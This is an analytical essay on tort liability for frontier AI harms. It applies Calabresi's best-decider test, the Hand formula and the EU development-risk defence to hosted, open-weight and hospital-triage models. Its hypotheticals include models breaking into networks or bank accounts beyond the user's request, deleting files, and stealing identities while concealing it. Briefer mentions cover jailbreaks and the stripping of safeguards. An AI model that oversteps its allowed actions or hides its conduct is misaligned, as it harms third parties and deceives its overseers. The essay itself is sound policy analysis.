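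A standard also works only for conduct that a court or agency can observe. Chakravarty and Kelsey's example of conduct that is hard to observe is the quality of the cement in an oil well. For an AI developer, it might be how hard its staff looked for dangerous behaviour before reporting that they found none. Chakravarty and Kelsey propose that victims bear losses below a threshold, and that for larger losses the injurer pays for the harm plus a fine. A pessimistic injurer then takes more care because it dwells on the fine, and a pessimistic victim stays careful because it dwells on the possibility of getting nothing. But to set the threshold and the fine correctly, the court would need to know the odds and how pessimistic both parties are.

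### Who should bear the uncertainty

Teitelbaum treats the effect of ambiguity on care as close to an error that the law should correct. Franzoni (2017), in *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty*, asks instead who should bear the uncertainty. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, had argued that some uncertainty about the odds cannot be removed and that disliking it is reasonable. The uncertainty is therefore a real cost, like the cost of care, and it falls on whoever bears the loss.

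In the 2015 model, each person holds a range of beliefs about the probability of harm, and everyone's beliefs have the same average. The wider the range, the more a person would pay to eliminate the uncertainty. Strict liability is better if the injurer dislikes uncertainty less than the victim does and can estimate the probability more precisely, because it moves the loss to the party that can bear it at lower cost. If developers and victims are equally ignorant, their estimates are equally imprecise, so the comparison depends only on which of them dislikes uncertainty less.

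The number of victims also matters, because the burden of uncertainty rises with the square of the loss: doubling the loss quadruples the burden. If a thousand people share a loss equally, their total burden is one-thousandth of what a single person with the same dislike of uncertainty would bear. Franzoni therefore finds that negligence is better when harm is spread over a very large number of victims, since under negligence they bear the loss as long as the injurer has taken proper care. This could apply to an AI system that costs a million people $20 each. It fits a catastrophe poorly, because the calculation is an approximation that works best for small losses, and the loss of a home or a life is large.

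Uncertainty does not always call for more precaution either. Franzoni finds that, under negligence, uncertainty justifies a higher standard of care only if the safest precautions are also the most reliable. For example, two safeguards might be available against a theft that has a 5 percent chance of happening. One is well understood and cuts the chance to 2 percent. The other is new, and experts think there is a 70 percent chance that it would prevent the theft completely and a 30 percent chance that it would do nothing, so the average risk would be 1.5 percent. Victims who strongly dislike uncertainty could reasonably prefer the first safeguard, even though the average risk is higher.

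Franzoni does not expect either rule to reach the ideal result. That would require a policy-maker who controls both how much care people take and how they share losses, which he describes as in effect regulation combined with social insurance. He also excludes risks that science could not have known about. Everyone in his model agrees on the average probability, so the model covers a milder kind of ignorance than Knightian uncertainty.

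In a later paper, *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, Franzoni (2024) drops the shared average and considers injurers and victims who look at the same evidence and reasonably reach different estimates, as people may do with an untested technology. Under strict liability, the injurer decides how much care to take, so its own estimate counts. Under negligence, he argues, the standard of care should follow the victims' estimate, because they will bear the harm that remains. In the earlier illustration, a developer with unlimited assets that put the chance of the $10 million loss at 0.1 percent would spend $86.12 on care. Members of the public who put it at 10 percent would want the developer to spend $115.57.

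When injurers are more optimistic than victims, Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages larger than the harm, because victims value the promise of extra compensation and injurers think they will rarely have to pay it. He acknowledges that the two sides may agree to this arrangement only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. A catastrophe also poses a more practical problem, since a company that cannot pay for the harm cannot pay extra damages either.

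These models all deal with harms that somebody has already thought of, whereas *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) studies harms that nobody has thought of. In one case, the injurer, the victim and the court all believe that an activity is safe. As far as any of them can tell, the right amount of care is zero, and the injurer takes none under either strict liability or negligence. The paper's argument for negligence concerns what other injurers can learn from a court's judgment after the first person has been hurt. Before the first injury, a regulator with the same beliefs would have no reason to set a standard either.

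## The cheapest cost avoider and the best decider

Shavell's regulator and a court applying negligence both have to work out how much care is right, which nobody can do well for a hazard that nobody understands. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should mainly reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. He thought the state could often do this best by choosing who pays for accidents and leaving safety decisions to that party, so that the state doesn't have to work out the right level of care itself.

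The right party to choose is the one that can reduce this sum most cheaply, which Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. He defined it by imagining that the law makes an arbitrary person pay for a certain kind of accident. That person would want to bribe others to behave more safely, and the cheapest cost avoider is the party most worth bribing.

In the bank example, the developer spent $2 million on tests and $1 million of expected losses remained, a total of $3 million. If the banks could reduce the risk just as much by checking transfers more carefully, but had to spend $3.5 million to do it, the total would be $4.5 million. Anyone who had to pay for the thefts would therefore do better to bribe the developer to take precautions than to bribe the banks. The idea is simplest in cases like this, where one party's precautions make the other's unnecessary.

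This comparison still requires knowing how much the tests reduce the risk. Two years after the book, Calabresi and a co-author proposed a test that a court could apply without such figures. They contrasted it with the standard economic account of negligence, which requires those figures.

### The Hand formula

That account comes from a 1947 case about a barge, which Anderson, in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, describes. A tugboat operator carelessly rearranged the lines holding a group of barges on the Hudson River. One of them, loaded with flour, drifted away, hit the propeller of another ship and sank. The judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept a watchman on board. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, quotes the formula Hand used, under which the owner is negligent if

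B < P·L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause.

When a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, P has to be the size of the reduction. In the bank example, the tests cut the risk by 4 percentage points, so P·L is $4 million and a developer that skips them is negligent. If they cut the risk by only 1 point, P·L would be $1 million and the developer could reasonably skip them. So a court has to know whether the reduction is larger or smaller than 2 points, and for a new kind of hazard it may have no evidence either way.

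The court also has to decide which precautions to consider. Anderson asks why Hand looked only at the watchman, when a stronger hull or a more careful crew on the other ship might also have prevented the loss. In a case about AI, a court could look at how the developer tested the model before release, chose its training data or monitored customers, or at the bank's own security. Anderson concludes that no general theory can settle which precautions to include, because the best choice depends on facts about each kind of accident.

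Some writers take such difficulties as reasons to prefer strict liability. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even small errors in applying the formula substantially distort how much care people take, including when the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Mario Rizzo also preferred strict liability to negligence. He argued in 1980 that tort law cannot achieve efficiency, partly because technology keeps changing, according to the summary in *The Economics of Strict Liability*.

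### Choosing who decides

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that courts stop weighing the costs and benefits of precautions. A court would decide only which party was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. That party, the best decider, would pay for the accident whether or not its decision had been reasonable.

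Under this test, a court considering the bank theft would ask whether the developer, the user or the bank had the best chance of discovering that the model could break into accounts, and of doing something about it. The court would not need to know whether the tests cut the risk by more than 2 points. Calabresi and Hirschoff concede that such comparisons can be hard, but they think courts will usually find them easier than the Hand formula, which requires a court to know what the right decision was as well as who could have acted on it. They also report that Hand warned in 1940 that nobody could in practice put numbers on the quantities in his formula.

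They argue that if everyone could foresee everything, the formula and the opposite rule would work equally well. Under the opposite rule, the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident for less than the accident cost. People would prevent the same accidents under both rules, which would differ only in who pays for the accidents that are not worth preventing. The choice of rule therefore depends on how people behave when their foresight is poor.

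A party's carelessness does not determine who the best decider is. Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a worker who uses a machine carelessly. The employer can still be the better decider if it knows that workers are sometimes careless and can buy a machine that is harder to misuse. By contrast, a baseball spectator who chooses a seat without a protective screen may be best placed to decide whether the view is worth the risk of being hit by a ball.

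The test is relative, so the best decider may know very little as long as the others know less. The party that can best weigh the costs is also not always the one that can best act. Calabresi and Hirschoff say that when these are different parties, a court has to compare their advantages, which makes the test harder to apply.

Posner objects that Calabresi's book condemned negligence law as "absurd" without studying how it worked in practice. He says later research supports the view that negligence liability reduces accidents, including car accidents. Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, accepts that negligence can work in theory and that evidence should decide which method works best. He still suspects that negligence works badly, because if people could judge the costs correctly in advance, they would take every precaution worth taking and courts would never find anyone negligent,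 but courts often do find people negligent. Neither side has comparable evidence about frontier AI, because there have been too few cases.

### When it is unclear who decides best

Sometimes a court cannot tell who the best decider is either. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, summarise in five steps how a society that cares only about efficiency would place costs as it becomes less certain:

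1. It favours arrangements under which people make informed choices between benefits and their costs, and between harms and the cost of avoiding them.
2. If it is unsure whether a benefit is worth its cost, it puts the cost on the party best placed to weigh the two.
3. For accidents and pollution, this suggests the party that can avoid the cost most cheaply.
4. If it does not know who that is, it puts the cost on the party that can most easily correct the mistake, by getting the cheapest cost avoider to act.
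5. Because bargaining is never free, it often has to decide whether private bargains or a collective decision will come closer to the result that perfect bargaining would produce.

Calabresi calls the party in the fourth step the best briber. Suppose a court cannot tell whether developers, banks or account holders could prevent AI thefts most cheaply. A few large banks could pay a developer to run more tests, or refuse to deal with it until it did, but millions of account holders could not organise to do the same. Putting the cost of the thefts on the banks would therefore leave a better chance of correcting any mistake the court made. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, though, nearly everybody is a possible victim and no group could bargain for them all. A collective decision, such as a law or an agency's order, may then be the only realistic way to influence the developer.

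Calabresi's 2005 essay ranks the methods by how much knowledge they require. Prohibition requires the most, negligence somewhat less, putting the cost on the best decider still less, and putting it on whoever can best find the best decider the least. This seems to support liability for hazards that nobody understands, because a state that knows too little to write a rule may still know who should bear the cost.

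But Calabresi is ranking what the state has to know, and when no one knows the hazards, the party that the state makes bear the costs may be guessing too. The ranking also leaves open the choice in the fifth step, which depends partly on whether the people at risk can bargain with the developer. Ignorance of the hazard does not make that bargaining any easier.

### The argument for charging the developer

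Many writers on AI liability have already concluded that developers should be the ones to pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to find that developers are the cheapest cost avoiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) sees a growing consensus on this point, subject to a range of caveats. If the ignorance is shared, the argument cannot rely on developers knowing the odds, but the best-decider test allows a version that does not need them to:

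- When nobody knows how likely a harm is, the main decision is whether to release the model now or study it for longer.
- The developer controls that decision.
- The cost of accidents should fall on the party best placed to weigh the decision and act on it.
- The developer should therefore pay for the harm.

Suppose three more months of study would cost a developer $50 million in lost income, and the model might cause $1 billion of harm. Waiting is worthwhile if the study would cut the chance of harm by more than 5 percentage points. No one knows whether it would. Under the best-decider test, the developer makes that guess and must pay for the harm if it guesses wrong.

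The weak point is the inference that whoever controls a decision is best placed to make it. A developer can have complete control over a release and still judge it poorly. In other cases, someone else makes the most important decision.

### A hosted model with an unexpected hacking skill

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Suppose a customer asks such a model to recover a lost password, and the model does so by breaking into another company's network. The developer had tested the model but hadn't discovered that it could do this.

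The argument works well here. The developer chose when to release the model and could have tested it for longer. It could also have released it to only a few customers at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. After release, it can watch how people use the model and withdraw it. The customer had no way of discovering the skill, and the company that suffered the break-in may never have heard of the model. Even if another three months of tests would have missed the skill, the developer had a better chance of finding it than either of them.

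It is harder to say who should pay if the customer meant to break in. The customer knew what he was doing, and the developer's terms of use probably forbade it. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a similar problem with lawnmowers. Someone who drives one down a pavement is using it so unusually that he can judge the risk better than the manufacturer can. But a manufacturer that warns people not to mow where there are stones should still pay when a stone hits a passer-by, because it can expect people to ignore the warning. Developers know that some customers will try to use their models for hacking, so forbidding it does not make the customer the only sensible party to hold liable.

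Developers may argue that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would accept this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could have weak safeguards and still escape liability. That fits the best-decider test fairly well, since a developer can more easily anticipate a simple trick than an ingenious one. When the customer and the developer are both better placed to decide than the victim, Calabresi and Hirschoff would generally let the victim sue either of them, and the one sued could then recover the money from the better decider.

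*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting developers that join a system of private governance from tort claims over users' misuse. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of their models. This protection would remove one of the developers' reasons to delay a release, so the private governing body would have to give them another.

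Making the developer pay for all harm could also make possible victims careless. Anderson describes a railway whose engines throw sparks onto a farmer's crops. If the railway always pays for the fires, the farmer has no reason to leave a gap between the crops and the track. Similarly, a company that ignored a published security flaw for a year might be the better decider about a break-in that used it, but would not be if the model had found a flaw that nobody knew about.

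### An open-weight model altered by others

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Suppose someone removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers.

The decision whether to release or wait matters even more here, because once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back and loses almost all control over the model. More study would help only if the developer anticipated what other people might do to the model. It can remove the safeguards itself to see what the model does without them, but it cannot try every change that thousands of other people might think of.

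*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that liability for adapted open-source models should fall first on whoever adapts them. This makes sense when the adaptation creates the danger. A company that retrains a model to give tax advice knows its customers, chooses the training material and can check the answers, while the original developer may not know that the service exists. It makes less sense when the model could already hack and the adapter only stopped it from refusing, because only the developer could have kept that skill from everybody.

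Calabresi and Hirschoff add that a court should look for the best decider among the groups that will actually bear the loss, because making anyone else liable achieves nothing. If the people who alter models for criminal purposes are anonymous or have no money, making them liable leaves the loss with their victims. The developer may then be the best decider among those who can pay, even though the criminals had more control over the attack.

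The worry that strict liability will hold back useful models is especially strong for open weights, because researchers and small companies can use them without paying. Much of the benefit therefore does not appear in the developer's accounts, so the developer can make the wrong decision about release even if it knows the model best.

### A hospital using a model for triage

Suppose a hospital adapts a general-purpose model to triage patients in its emergency department, ranking them by who needs treatment first, and the model sometimes gives a low priority to people with an unusual kind of heart attack.

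Here the hospital chooses between acting now and studying for longer. It could run the model for six months without showing staff the rankings, then compare the rankings with the nurses' decisions. The developer's earlier choice about when to release the general-purpose model affected this risk much less. The hospital also knows its patients, its staff and what happens when someone waits too long. On these facts, the hospital is the better decider about whether to use the model for triage.

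This changes if the developer sells the model specifically for triage, because it then expects that use and should have studied it. It also changes if the developer keeps updating the model. A hospital that tested the model in March may not know that an update in May made it worse at recognising heart attacks. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes holding developers and deployers jointly liable for continuously deployed systems, and letting developers escape liability only if they disclose enough about what went into the system. This information could help the hospital judge the model if its staff could understand it.

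Some errors are also too rare for one hospital to notice. Suppose the model makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 10,000. A hospital that sees 40,000 emergency patients a year would have about four such cases, and its doctors might attribute each to bad luck. Two hundred hospitals of that size would have about 800, and someone who collected reports from all of them could see the pattern. The developer is an obvious candidate to collect them.

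### Segal's "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor"

Segal (2026) uses medical AI as one of the main examples in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*. Segal argues that courts tend to blame the most visible person at the scene, such as the doctor, who often has no real control over the system that caused the harm. Segal would instead place liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and govern an AI system's risks at scale. Signs of such a party include control over the training data, model design and monitoring system, and an ability to see risks across a whole population.

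Segal builds openly on Calabresi's work with Hirschoff, which had already identified the cheapest cost avoider with the party best placed to weigh the costs and act. This is therefore less of a break with Calabresi than the title suggests. Segal usefully adds a list of signs that a party is best placed. That phrase is vague, but a court could check fairly easily who chose the training data or who receives the error reports. The ability to see risks across a population is especially relevant to a poorly understood hazard, because a party with that ability is likely to learn about the danger first.

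However, the signs can point to different parties. The developer of an open-weight model controls its training data and design but cannot monitor most of its users. In the triage case, the developer may control the model while only the hospitals know which patients died. Most of the signs also concern control and monitoring, so they are weak evidence of who understands the benefits. A developer could show all of them and still know less than a hospital about whether faster triage is worth an occasional mistake.

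Courts would also have to avoid discouraging the monitoring that Segal values. If a developer becomes liable because it collects error reports, it has a reason to stop collecting them. To prevent this, a court would have to ask who could have monitored the system at reasonable cost, whether or not anyone did. This fits Segal's emphasis on who is best placed to observe the risk, but it brings back some of the cost judgments that the best-decider test was supposed to avoid.

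### Developers with reasons to decide badly

A developer may be well placed to weigh a decision and still have a strong incentive to get it wrong. Suppose again that waiting three months would cost it $50 million, but that $40 million of this is profit that would go to rivals. Society loses only the other $10 million, because customers who buy from a rival still get a model. With $1 billion of possible harm, waiting is worthwhile for society if further study cuts the risk by more than 1 percentage point, but the developer will wait only if it cuts the risk by more than 5 points. If study would cut the risk by 3 points, the developer releases the model too early, even though it expects to pay for all the harm.

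Making every developer liable gives rivals a reason to be careful too, but each still gains by releasing first. In this example, a court could correct the developer's choice by making it pay five times the harm. But the court would need to know how much of the lost income went to rivals, and few companies could pay $5 billion. Requiring all developers to wait would stop customers from moving between them, but it would take a collective decision.

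A developer close to insolvency has a simpler reason to take risks, since it has little left to lose. Both problems seriously weaken the argument that the developer should pay because it controls the release. They do less damage to Calabresi and Hirschoff's own test, which requires judging realistically whether a party will bear the cost and act sensibly on it. A developer that will never pay fails that test, regardless of how much it knows.

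Calabresi and Melamed's fourth step suggests making someone who can influence the developer pay for the harm. Calabresi notes that bankruptcy law already does something similar to lenders, who lose money if they don't warn early enough that a business is failing. A large investor, or a company that rents out computing power, could refuse to support a developer that had not tested its model properly. It would know less about the model than the developer, but it might be able to tell whether the developer had looked for dangers at all.

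### A public body as the decider

If the developer's incentives are that poor, a public body might decide better, because it does not lose customers when a release is late. It can also compare models from different companies and collect reports from all 200 hospitals, including those that use different developers' models. For example, AISI tested models from several laboratories and found that hacking skill was rising across the industry, which would have been harder for a developer to see from its own models alone.

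Calabresi and Hirschoff think prohibitions are appropriate where society can judge with some confidence that an activity is not worth its cost. Where there is serious doubt, they prefer to choose the best decider and leave the decision to it. Shared ignorance of frontier AI's hazards looks like a clear case of serious doubt, so their article supports liability more than a ban.

A public body may also find it hard to get the information it needs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers may have difficulty conveying some of what they know about their models, even when they try. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015) acknowledges that an agency has an obvious problem weighing costs and benefits if it lacks the relevant knowledge and cannot get it. Posner adds that Calabresi's book often treated government intervention as if it cost nothing, although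 governments fail as markets do.

Some of these objections also apply to the developer. If nobody knows whether three months of study would reduce the risk, the developer cannot weigh the costs and benefits properly either, and it is also tempted to get ahead of its rivals. In the example above, the public body would order the delay if it thought the study would cut the risk by more than 1 point. It could easily be wrong, but it would at least be comparing the risk with the cost to society instead of the cost to one company.

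Neither the developer nor a public body is likely to be the better decider about everything. The developer will usually be better at judging its own model's peculiarities and choosing what to test next. A public body has the stronger claim to decide when the answer depends on comparing several developers, or when competition pushes all of them to release too soon. But a public body does not pay damages when it makes a mistake, so it lacks the incentive that Calabresi and Hirschoff relied on. It needs some other check, such as a duty to publish its reasons or court review of its orders.

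### Dangers hidden at the time of sale

In their 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff also imagine a drug that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning would not help users much, because they cannot tell whether they are at risk. The manufacturer may not be able to tell either when it sells the drug, but it can compare the cost of the injuries with the cost of research into a safer drug or a test that would identify the people at risk. Users cannot realistically make this comparison, so the manufacturer is the best decider.

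If the manufacturer develops a reliable test for who is at risk and sells it with the product, the party that should bear the loss may change. Users of a cosmetic with many close substitutes can buy something else if they know they are at risk, so they are probably the better deciders. But a patient whose life only one drug can save has no real choice, even knowing the risk, so the manufacturer should still pay. This holds even if the manufacturer cannot yet make the drug safer, because the relevant choice is between accepting the injuries and doing more research.

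This reasoning also applies well to a frontier model with a known but poorly understood fault. Suppose a developer knows that its model occasionally deletes a user's files but doesn't know why. A warning would help users little because they can't tell when it will happen, but the developer can investigate the cause. Making the developer pay for the losses gives it a reason to investigate, even if it could not have fixed the fault before release.

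In the drug example, the manufacturer can decide how much research the injuries justify because somebody already knows that one user in a million loses a leg. A developer cannot make that calculation for a harm that nobody suspects. The prospect of paying damages might still persuade it to look more widely for dangers. The law professor Page defends strict liability for product risks unknown at the time of sale partly for this reason, but calls the incentive modest.

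Calabresi offers a broader reason for making the developer pay. Someone who opens a shoe business bears the loss if it fails, whether or not he should have known it would, just as he keeps the profit if it does unexpectedly well. By the same reasoning, a developer that profits when its model proves more useful than expected should pay when it proves more dangerous. A development-risk defence would excuse the developer if the danger could not have been discovered with the knowledge available at release. Courts would then have to decide what the developer could have known, a question Calabresi and Hirschoff meant their test to avoid.

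## Liability for hazards that could not be known at release

In Beshada v. Johns-Manville (1982), workers made ill by asbestos, and the families of some who had died, sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers argued that nobody had known of the danger to workers like these until the 1960s. New Jersey's supreme court held that this was no defence even if it was true. The court reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries by raising their prices, and would invest more in safety if they had to pay. It also thought that a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would hopelessly confuse a jury.

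Two years later the same court largely retreated in Feldman v. Lederle, a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. It decided that a drug company has to warn only of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered at the time, although the company must prove that the knowledge was not available. The court limited Beshada to its own facts. In 1991 California's supreme court took a similar position on asbestos in Anderson v. Owens-Corning, deciding that a manufacturer has to warn of a risk that was "known or knowable" from the best generally recognised science when it sold the product.

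Galligan (1991), in *Strict Liability in Action*, thinks that the California test turns strict liability for missing warnings back into negligence. In his account, what many American courts call strict liability is negligence with one change: the court presumes that the manufacturer knew of the danger, then asks whether selling the product was reasonable. In the Hand formula, this means subtracting the cost of discovering the risk, which he writes as BK, from the burden of the precaution. The manufacturer is liable if

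B − BK < P·L

Suppose a developer would have had to spend $20 million on research to find a fault in its model and another $2 million to fix it, and the fix would have prevented $4 million of expected harm. Under ordinary negligence the burden is $22 million, so the developer owes nothing. Under Galligan's formula the burden is only $2 million, so the developer pays. Because the formula ignores the cost of discovery, the developer would pay even if no amount of research could have found the fault.

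Judging by hindsight in this way is still milder than full strict liability. If the fix had cost $10 million, even a developer that knew about the fault could reasonably have left it unfixed. A court using Galligan's formula would excuse that developer, but full strict liability would make it pay for the harm.

### The European defence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is closer to Feldman than to Beshada. This product liability law treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is strictly liable for harm that a defective product causes. Under the development-risk defence, however, it is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

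Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The company in the earlier example, whose network a hosted model broke into, would have to rely on other law. Models already on sale stay under the old directive of 1985. But if a developer substantially changes one of them with an update, the changed model counts as a new product.

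According to the directive's preamble, as reproduced by the online law collection Lexaris, a court assessing this defence should consider the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not what the company knew. A developer could therefore lose because of a little-known paper that it had never read. California's test is easier for developers to meet, because it refers to generally recognised knowledge. The directive also requires that the defect was impossible to discover. A developer cannot use the defence if it skipped an available test that would have revealed the defect, so the defence does not cover many of the hazards that nobody has looked for yet.

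Secret knowledge is harder to classify. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence about the speed of its research that METR found most informative. If a developer similarly withheld evidence of a dangerous fault, a rival whose model had the same fault could argue that the knowledge was not accessible, and might escape liability for a danger that the first developer had already discovered.

Whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on how broadly courts describe the defect. Suppose a model deletes a family's photographs after an odd sequence of requests. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that particular fault before release, but every developer knows that models sometimes do things nobody predicted. The defence may succeed if courts treat the particular fault as the defect, but it will almost always fail if they treat the defect as a tendency to behave unpredictably. The directive's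 wording seems to support the narrower reading, but courts have yet to interpret it.

The new defence also depends on what could be known over a longer period. Under the 1985 directive, it depended on what people could have known when the product went on sale. The new text adds what they could have known "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and one passage of the preamble mentions only that period, although another names both. A developer that runs a hosted model would therefore probably lose the defence for harm after the fault becomes discoverable. This gives the developer a reason to respond quickly to evidence of a fault, but not to release the model more cautiously.

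Member states can exclude the defence. A country that already does so may continue if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific types of product, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. A government could try to justify a new exclusion for frontier models on grounds of public security.

So far few countries have used this freedom. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, reported in September that most draft laws kept the defence. Finland excludes it altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany does not allow it for products of genetic engineering.

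Finland has done without the defence for nearly four decades, so its experience helps test the claim that manufacturers need it. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* describes a Finnish working group's report, which found no sign that insurers had refused to cover unknown risks or that small companies had been forced out of risky fields. The group considered the effect on innovation uncertain and objected that the defence would leave consumers without compensation after the most unexpected accidents. A Swedish report favoured keeping the defence because, in the worst case, losing it could make it difficult for risky high-tech companies to insure themselves against undiscoverable defects. For ordinary products, Finland's experience is stronger evidence than Sweden's prediction. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because a single fault in one could injure many people at once.

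### Whether an unknown cost can change conduct

The economic objection to charging for undiscoverable harm is that a company cannot respond to a cost it does not know about. In Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum's model, an injurer takes no care in an activity that everyone believes to be safe, even under strict liability. If an asbestos manufacturer had no idea in 1940 that its product was dangerous, the prospect of a judgment in 1982 could not have made it print a warning. Holding it liable would only move money from the company to the victims, and health or accident insurance can often compensate them more cheaply than a lawsuit.

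This argument is convincing for a particular harm that nobody has thought of. But a developer of frontier models knows that earlier models have surprised it, so it can prepare for surprises in general.

Suppose one in ten of a developer's past releases caused a serious harm that nobody had predicted, and that such a harm costs $500 million. The developer can expect the next release to cause $50 million of harm on average, although it doesn't know what form the harm will take. It could release the model to a tenth of its customers for the first three months, which would cost it $20 million in lost income. If a fault appeared then, it would do only a tenth of the damage, and the developer could fix it before releasing the model to everyone else, so the expected harm would fall to $5 million.

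A developer that has to pay for unforeseen harm starts with the smaller release, because spending $20 million on it would save $45 million in damages. If the law excuses harm that nobody could have discovered, the smaller release still costs $20 million but saves nothing in damages, so the developer's only reason to choose it is the risk to its reputation.

The developer could instead delay the release, look harder for faults beforehand, or keep money in reserve for unexpected claims. A reserve makes it more likely that victims will be paid. It can prevent accidents only indirectly, because a developer that knows it will have to pay has more reason to be careful.

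The example assumes that harm appears quickly and grows with the number of users. Asbestos diseases take decades to develop, so a three-month trial would not have revealed them. A small first release also offers little protection if a single customer could use the model to cause the whole loss.

The figure of one in ten is doubtful too, because it comes from older models and the next model may fail in new ways. The smaller release is worth its cost only if the chance of a surprise is above about 4.4 percent, and it is possible that nobody knows whether it is. Strict liability at least gives the developer a reason to estimate that chance as well as it can.

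### Emergent behaviour and the decision to release

In 2026 Weil and Ramakrishnan disagreed over whether negligence could cover such hazards. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that negligence "has no purchase" when science cannot predict or prevent emergent behaviour, which a model develops without anyone having designed it. In Weil's view, a court in such a case cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil therefore wants strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities that already carry strict liability.

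Weil's argument depends on how courts usually apply negligence. He points out that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. He expects that courts likewise won't ask whether a developer should have built such a system at all.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, one judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot make a model safe enough may have a duty not to release it.

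Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan thinks that arguing the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent would invite punitive damages. But the suits he cites mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, which developers already know to test for, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a hazard that no one had foreseen.

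Weil goes too far, because a court could find a developer negligent for not starting with a smaller release, which is a precaution against behaviour that nobody can predict. To do so reliably, though, the court would have to decide whether the chance of a surprise was above 4.4 percent. The drug case is easier because the company knew, or should have known, that its drug was too dangerous. If a developer knows only that new models can be surprising, the court has little basis for judging whether this release was reasonable. Ramakrishnan shows that negligence law can apply to the decision to release, but the court may have to guess when no one knows the hazards.

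Causation is also hard for victims to prove. A victim who claims that the developer tested too little must show that more tests would have prevented the injury, but more tests might not have revealed emergent behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In Zuchowicz v. United States, Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that a jury may infer causation if the defendant's carelessness made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. This does not help much if the missing tests could not have revealed the danger, because skipping them did not make the accident more likely. Causation is easier to prove if the release itself was careless, since the accident would not have happened without the release.

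Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also depends on foreseeability. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" even when people take reasonable care (quoted in Weil). A court would not have to find that the particular harm was foreseeable, but it would have to accept that frontier AI is dangerous in general. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that strict liability fits AI because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. In Europe, a developer could use the same ignorance as part of its defence, provided that everyone else shared it.

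A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Under it, developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm and could not use a model's unexpected behavior as a defense.

### A rule for malfunctions

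Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may struggle to prove carelessness and proposes a malfunction rule to help them. If a victim shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or as a breach of people's clear expectations of safety. A model would malfunction under either definition if it hacked into bank accounts when asked to make money.

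Under a similar rule, European courts will have to presume that a product is defective if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption or prove the development-risk defence. The victim of an undiscoverable fault could therefore easily establish that the model was defective and still lose the case.

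Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, starts from almost the same idea as Ramakrishnan's first definition but goes further. It would make the developer liable however careful it had been, whereas under Ramakrishnan's rule the developer could still persuade a jury that it had been careful. The bill would apply when a model's conduct would be a tort for a human, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. Weil gives the example of a user who tells a model to start a profitable internet business, after which the model steals people's identities and hides what it has done.

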